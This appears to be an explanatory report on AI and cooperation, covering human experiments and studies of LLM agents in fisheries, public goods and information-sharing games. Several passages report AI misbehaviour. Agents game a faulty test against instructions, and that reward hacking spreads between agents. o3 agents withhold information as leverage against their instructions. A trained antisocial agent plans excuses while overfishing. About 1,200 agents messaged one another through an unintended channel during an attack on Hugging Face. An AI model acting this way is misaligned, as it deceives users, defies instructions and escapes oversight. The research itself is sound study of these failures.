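AI has done well at writing statements that people with different opinions can agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the Habermas Machine, a mediator in the everyday sense, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated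 election uses these predictions to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in response.

The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Members' opinions also moved closer together. The statements gave weight to dissenting opinions without losing the majority. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

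The human mediators were other participants, whom the researchers paid to do the job well. An experienced professional mediator might have been harder to beat. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. If everyone in the group believes something false, the statement can clearly assert it. A very small minority may have little effect on the wording, even when its members care most about the question.

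The main reason for caution in applying this result to failures of cooperation is that the participants never had to pay for anything they agreed to. An AI could easily draft a statement that all ten of the residents who wanted a shared garden would sign, such as "We would like a garden, and everyone should pay a fair share." Each of them can mean it and still leave the others to pay. They already agree about the garden, so finding common ground doesn't solve their problem.

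The Habermas Machine could still help in two ways. First, some groups fail to act because they disagree, or think they do, and they can't design a rule for sharing costs until they settle what they want. Second, agreement can affect behaviour, as it did when Ostrom and colleagues let their players talk. But those players made promises to one another, while members of a Habermas Machine group write to the machine, and they may feel less bound by a promise to people they have never spoken to. A good test would be to have groups agree on a statement about sharing a cost, then privately ask each member to pay their share.

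AI can also help people talk to one another directly. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, 1,574 Americans chatted online about gun control, and an AI offered some of them more considerate ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect the other side, but opinions about guns didn't change. Greater respect may be more useful in a social dilemma than changed opinions, because people in that situation usually need trust more than agreement.

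### When other people may be using AI

AI can affect cooperation even among people who don't use it. Atella-Suri and Kube told 161 people that they were not allowed to use AI for their decisions. About half learned that nobody else in their group was allowed to use it either, and the rest learned that some group members might be using it. They then played the public goods game and the weakest-link game, once each.

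People gave 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a fall of 22%. In the weakest-link game, effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.40. The researchers had expected it to rise, because they thought people would trust AI users to see that everyone does best by working hard. The sample was fairly small and both differences are only just statistically significant, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

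People seem to have had different reasons in the two games. In the weakest-link game, they expected less effort from the others, which is enough to explain the result because even a small loss of trust can greatly reduce effort there. Suppose each of the other three independently puts in either 20 hours or none. Putting in 20 is the better bet only if the chance that all three do so is at least 62.5%, which requires each to be about 86% likely to do it. In the public goods game, people expected others to give only slightly less, and the difference could easily have been chance. But the amount they thought others would consider appropriate clearly fell. They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI.

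It's unclear how far this result extends. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment with several two-player games and found that people were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, but not when they were merely unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Atella-Suri and Kube's participants in Bonn did react to uncertainty alone, even though they knew that a human would make every final decision. Perhaps people see a partner with an AI adviser as calculating, but give the benefit of the doubt to a partner who might be a machine. In another experiment that Atella-Suri and Kube describe, giving one player AI assistance did not significantly change how often pairs cooperated, but the players without it thought their partners more competitive and less warm.

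Some people will even pay to punish others for using AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had already done a task with or without AI. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on AI completely, and they punished heavier users more than lighter ones. In a workplace, this could discourage people from admitting that they use AI, or from using it for work that would benefit their colleagues.

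These reactions could weaken as AI becomes ordinary at work, or as people learn what it advises. Only about half of Gemini's recommendations were to free ride, so they don't support the assumption that all AI users will do so. But if most chatbots did advise free riding, the suspicion would be justified and would probably grow.

### Small stakes and borrowed authority

The players in these games had very little to lose. In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, giving all 100 tokens cost a player about 4p. In the flood game, the most anyone could earn in a round was 50 cents. It is easy to be generous with such small sums, and a friendly word from an AI may be enough to change someone's decision. When Ostrom and colleagues gave players more tokens, which made the temptation stronger, talking helped them less. Even if an AI can persuade someone to give up an extra three cents, it may not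 be able to persuade a government to close a coal mine.

Most of these games also lasted less than half an hour, and the players had no say in whether a planner rearranged their links or a chatbot talked to them before each decision. Outside a laboratory, someone has to introduce the system, and the people it would restrain can object. A planner needs authority to move free riders to new neighbourhoods, and a fishing fleet that expects an AI to cut its quota can refuse to join. Koster and colleagues partly addressed this problem by letting players vote, but only on two rules that the researchers had already set up, and nobody could leave the game with the money.

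Participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues often let ChatGPT decide for them, even though people reacted badly when a partner did the same. Delegating may therefore create a small social dilemma, in which each person gains some convenience but makes others a little less willing to cooperate.

People who choose their own AI will also tend to choose one that serves them. A council might want residents to use an adviser that encourages them to contribute, but residents may prefer one that gives them reasons not to. The selfish adviser in the flood game made its users poorer, so they had good reason to drop it. In a true social dilemma, it would make each user richer at everyone else's expense, so users would have good reason to keep it and recommend it to others.

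How long an effect needs to last depends on what the AI does. A rule that makes free riding unprofitable works for as long as it is in force, even if people forget the reason for it. A network in which people can drop bad partners also works for as long as it is in place. Persuasion works only while people stay persuaded, and in the flood game its effect hardly lasted two rounds. To look for a lasting effect, Mutzner and colleagues had their players make one further decision after the main game, in a prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group. Players who had given more in the main game were more likely to cooperate, and it made no difference whether they had thought one of the group was an AI.

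The clearest lasting effect in any of these experiments was a loss of cooperation. In 2023 Shirado and colleagues had 150 pairs of people repeatedly steer small robot cars towards each other on a narrow road. Each driver wanted to get through quickly, but someone had to give way. This is the game of chicken, and the fairest way to play it is to take turns. Pairs who drove unaided often learned to do that. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but when the car steered itself to avoid a crash, drivers stopped taking turns and looked after themselves. They rarely talked, even when they could. They still didn't take turns after the researchers switched the steering system off, because it had prevented the crashes that would have taught them to.

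## Do more capable AI agents cooperate better with one another?

A self-driving car decides when to give way to other drivers, and people who use AI agents to buy, bargain or manage a shared resource hand over many more decisions about whether to cooperate. If the agents free ride whenever they gain by it, today's social dilemmas will recur in every market that uses them, but if they tend to cooperate, some dilemmas may ease without new laws or contracts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could eventually outnumber those that involve a person.

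Newer models nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' games when they had no contracts or similar methods, but they were instructed to maximise their own points. Results were more mixed in experiments with other games and other instructions.

### Five agents and a lake

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents, usually five, share a fishery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the agents learn what everyone caught, discuss it and continue, for up to 12 months. Their instructions are to catch as much as they can over the long run.

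Suppose five agents each take 10 tonnes of fish from a full lake of 100 tonnes. The remaining 50 tonnes double to 100, so the agents can do the same every month. If one agent takes 20 tonnes instead, 40 remain and grow to only 80. To refill the lake, the group then has to catch 30 tonnes the next month instead of 50. If the agents share that loss equally, each catches 4 tonnes less, so the greedy agent still gains 6 tonnes overall, while the other four lose 4 each.

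Most groups destroyed the fishery. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues note in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) that the larger commercial models survived more often. Talking to one another helped the agents, as it had helped Ostrom's players. Telling an agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take also helped, for example that taking 20 tonnes each would empty the lake in a month.

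That line doesn't change anyone's payoffs. It may have worked partly as a moral appeal, but it probably also helped because many agents had not worked out how their catches would affect the lake. If so, they had a knowledge problem as well as a social dilemma, and more capable models should do better.

Some more capable agents do cooperate better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool that also doubles each round. GPT-5 and o3 sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run, but so did GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. o4-mini did so in only two of five runs. Borah's game gives every agent a share of whatever stays in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive than in GovSim.

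### When reasoning leads to free riding

Thinking ahead favours cooperation in a fishery, because even a selfish agent will want fish next month. In a public goods game, it may discourage cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), tested this with seven copies of the same model at a time. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between two groups, one that let members reward and punish one another and one that did not. Each agent also received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. The agents could not talk to one another, and their instructions gave them no goal.

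| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often agents gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Llama and GPT-4o answer without a long chain of reasoning, whereas the other models are trained to reason step by step. An o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama agents gave slightly more than the people in the experiment on which the game was based, who gave an average of 18.3 tokens. The people punished more often than they rewarded, while the Llama agents gave about 17 rewards for every punishment.

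It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the free riding, since these models differ in many other ways. When the researchers turned up o3-mini's reasoning effort, its average contribution rose. But they could afford only one run at the highest setting, and it was erratic. The agents in that run earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had given or punished. Ostrom's players had also ended up worse off when they could fine one another but not talk.

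### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested AI agents in a setting where they gained nothing by free riding. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. Each agent always had two tasks to do, and each task needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for pieces and send them without limit or cost, and a sender kept its own copy. An agent earned $10,000 for each task it finished, but its instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

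The best plan is easy to see. An agent should ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

Many of the AI groups finished far fewer tasks. To learn whether the agents were unwilling to cooperate or just incompetent, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents only had to share what they held and submit their tasks. In another, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit. The table shows the number of tasks finished as a share of the number the simple program finished.

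| Model | Normal play | Software makes the requests | Software does the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents knew how to do the job, because they did it almost perfectly when software handled the sharing, but they failed when success depended on their own willingness to share. In 39% of their private notes, they planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent thought a piece of information would make "a great bargaining chip", even though the agents could have shared everything without losing anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at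 asking for what it needed.

The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. In normal play its agents answered 95% of requests, yet their output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. In every round, the software requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, so the agents may have had too many messages to handle. If so, the test makes them look less willing to cooperate than they are, and the same may be true of o3.

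Small changes greatly increased some models' output. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum. Spelling out the best plan doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings raised o3-mini's output by 29% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, perhaps because Claude had used that information to follow the group's progress.

Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability (measured by a public ranking) and tasks finished was only 0.16. With so few models, the true relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. So the experiment shows that capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, but not that it makes cooperation worse. All eight models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best.

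Some of the newest models are much better at free sharing, even without instructions to share. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to predict. Each agent could test a function at only eight points, and its score depended only on its own predictions. The agents knew about a message board, but nobody told them to use it or mentioned that they were all working on the same functions.

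Among OpenAI's models, the stronger ones posted more messages. GPT-6 Luna posted nothing, GPT-5.6 Terra about 7 messages a run, GPT-6.1 Sol about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 35. The pattern doesn't hold across developers. Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing, and the stronger Fable 5.1 posted about 5 messages a run, mostly useless final summaries.

Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. Sol and Astra improved by about 0.1, where a perfect score is 1. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 0.63 to 0.94, although it posted fewer messages than Astra. In the runs the researchers examined closely, Astra's agents used up most of their tests before comparing results. An Argon agent instead asked the others to "HOLD" their tests until it had reported its first findings, and the Argon agents then divided the remaining tests among themselves.

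This teamwork is impressive, but the agents were all copies of one model and gave up nothing by posting messages, so the experiment can't show whether Argon would give up anything for a stranger's agent. Teamwork among agents can also be unwelcome. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared storage area that nobody had meant them to use for messaging, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

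### The maker matters more than size

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of models in social dilemmas, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The models did about equally well in coordination games such as the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once.

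A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Across generations, cooperation by OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. A business that replaced its purchasing agent with the latest version could therefore get a much less cooperative one without knowing it.

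Models also differed in how they played the tenth round, which they knew would be the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro may therefore seem trustworthy until its last interaction with a partner.

The overall cooperation rates are not quite comparable. The nine most advanced models faced only fixed programs, such as one that always defects, and played each combination once. The smaller models also played one another. Comparing how the models responded to a partner's last move is fairer because it depends less on the mix of partners they met. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%. After a partner defected, both rarely cooperated.

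### Laws, leaders and kings

Human communities rarely depend on good character alone, so researchers have also let agents govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a fishery like GovSim's, in which each needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. The agents could write laws, such as catch limits, as short computer programs and vote on them. The software enforced any law that passed.

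When there were enough fish for everyone, 75% of groups with lawmaking lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. After accounting for the six such comparisons Rehm made, this difference could be due to chance. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, lawmaking barely helped, and only 2.5% of groups avoided starvation.

In those shrinking lakes, agents often proposed expelling a member and then voted the proposal down. Rejecting an expulsion is not clearly a failure of cooperation, since the expelled member would be worse off. But the votes depended heavily on how the proposal was presented. When Rehm showed agents one expulsion law in several forms, it passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody.

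Two changes each raised survival in the shrinking lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, but in very different ways. Agents that reasoned for longer expelled members in all eleven of their successful runs, while agents with a shared treasury of 100 units mostly used it to feed everyone.

Leaders can help too. In Faulkner and colleagues' version of the fishery, four candidates each proposed a policy every month and the other agents elected one of them. These groups lasted more than twice as long as groups without a leader and had 55% higher welfare. The researchers wrote the candidates' characters, which ranged from altruistic to competitive, and voters most often chose candidates who cared about the group.

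Leadership without limits had the opposite effect in Borah's experiments. One of the four agents moved last each round, after seeing what the others had taken. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Four equals | A leader with the same limit as the others | A leader who may take everything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
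| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but GPT-5 went from complete success to complete failure when the leader no longer had a limit, while the older GPT-4o restrained itself without one. A model that behaves well among equals may therefore be a poor choice to put in charge of a shared resource.

### How cheating spreads

Ostrom's farmers were willing to follow the rules if their neighbours did. AI agents seem to take cues, including bad ones, from their neighbours in a similar way. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

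Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, and the system automatically marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

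In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 attempts to cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those attempts still cheated. They could see in the record a method that passed the test. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Early warnings from honest teammates worked much better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. But in another experiment, 82% of agents ignored a warning when the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when it had not ruled on it. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

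Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This may not hold in other settings, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

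This cheating harms the user who wants working code but not the other agents. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But if agents learn from one another what they can get away with, free riding might spread among them in the same way.

### A fault or faithful service?

An agent that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma may be doing what its user wants. If the user asked for as much money as possible and will never meet the other side again, an agent that cooperates is giving away the user's money. People don't usually blame a lawyer for getting a client the better half of a deal. But many users would not want an agent to cheat strangers on their behalf, and an agent without instructions on this has to guess.

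Other failures to cooperate benefit nobody. The o3 agents that withheld information had clear instructions to help the group and gained nothing by disobeying. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model were each told to keep their own user's power on, and all drew on a shared reserve that refilled more slowly as it ran low. The three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough to meet demand. When it didn't, they drained it and left their own users short of power later.

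The researchers calculated that selfish agents who gave reasonable weight to the future would have kept the reserve going. The agents in the study could not talk or see what the others had taken, which made restraint harder to sustain, but exhausting the reserve would still have served their users poorly.

Agents can also serve their users badly by being too cooperative. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had agents play the game in which Milinski's students tried to avoid a disaster. Four of the five models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when there was no risk, so their users would have lost the money for nothing. When asked separately, several models could identify the choice that paid more, but they kept giving the same amount.

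When the instructions stressed that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models gave less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna learned to give little when the risk was low and its fair share when the risk was high. The others seem to have split the target evenly out of habit. That habit helps when every agent shares it, because it settles how much each should give. But it fails easily in mixed groups, where one agent that stopped giving in the last round often caused the group to miss the target because the others gave exactly their fair share.

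A good agent in a social dilemma would therefore notice whether cooperation brought any benefit, cooperate with partners who also cooperated, and stop when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.6's responses to its partner's last move come close to this, though playing against fixed programs is an easy test.

### Training or institutions?

Developers can clearly change how cooperative a model is, since their models differ so much. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will rely less on clever instructions and more on training agents as teams. That should help with failures that serve nobody, such as withholding information that an agent loses nothing by sharing. But training one company's agents to work towards a shared goal does not teach them to deal fairly with another company's agents, and agents can also use good teamwork to run a cartel.

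Another weakness of training is that nearly everyone has to do it. In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained an agent to be antisocial and added it to groups of four agents that could sustain a GovSim fishery. None of the resulting groups lasted the 12 months. In one run the antisocial agent, Luke, planned his excuse in advance, then took 30 tonnes while the others took 10 each. When they challenged him, he agreed to take 10 the next time.

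Developers may also have a reason not to train their agents to cooperate. If most agents are cooperative, a company can attract customers by selling one that exploits them. Whether such an agent would prosper depends on how agents are grouped. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents gradually copied whichever model earned the most. When the population was a single group of six, the model that gave least tended to take over, because the lowest contributor in a group always earns the most. In a population of 30 that kept mixing at random, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best when groups that missed their target faced a moderate or high risk of losing their savings. Groups with too many low contributors missed the target and lost their savings, which put low contributors at a disadvantage in the larger population.

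Institutions don't require every agent to have good character. A small bonus was enough to get the o3 agents to share, and contracts made cooperation profitable for the selfish agents in Tewolde and colleagues' games. Where users' interests conflict, this is the more promising remedy because it doesn't require an agent to act against its user. Agents still have to be competent enough to use the rules and willing to vote for good ones, and training could help with both. Somebody also has to limit what a leader can take, because GPT-5 did not limit what it took as leader.
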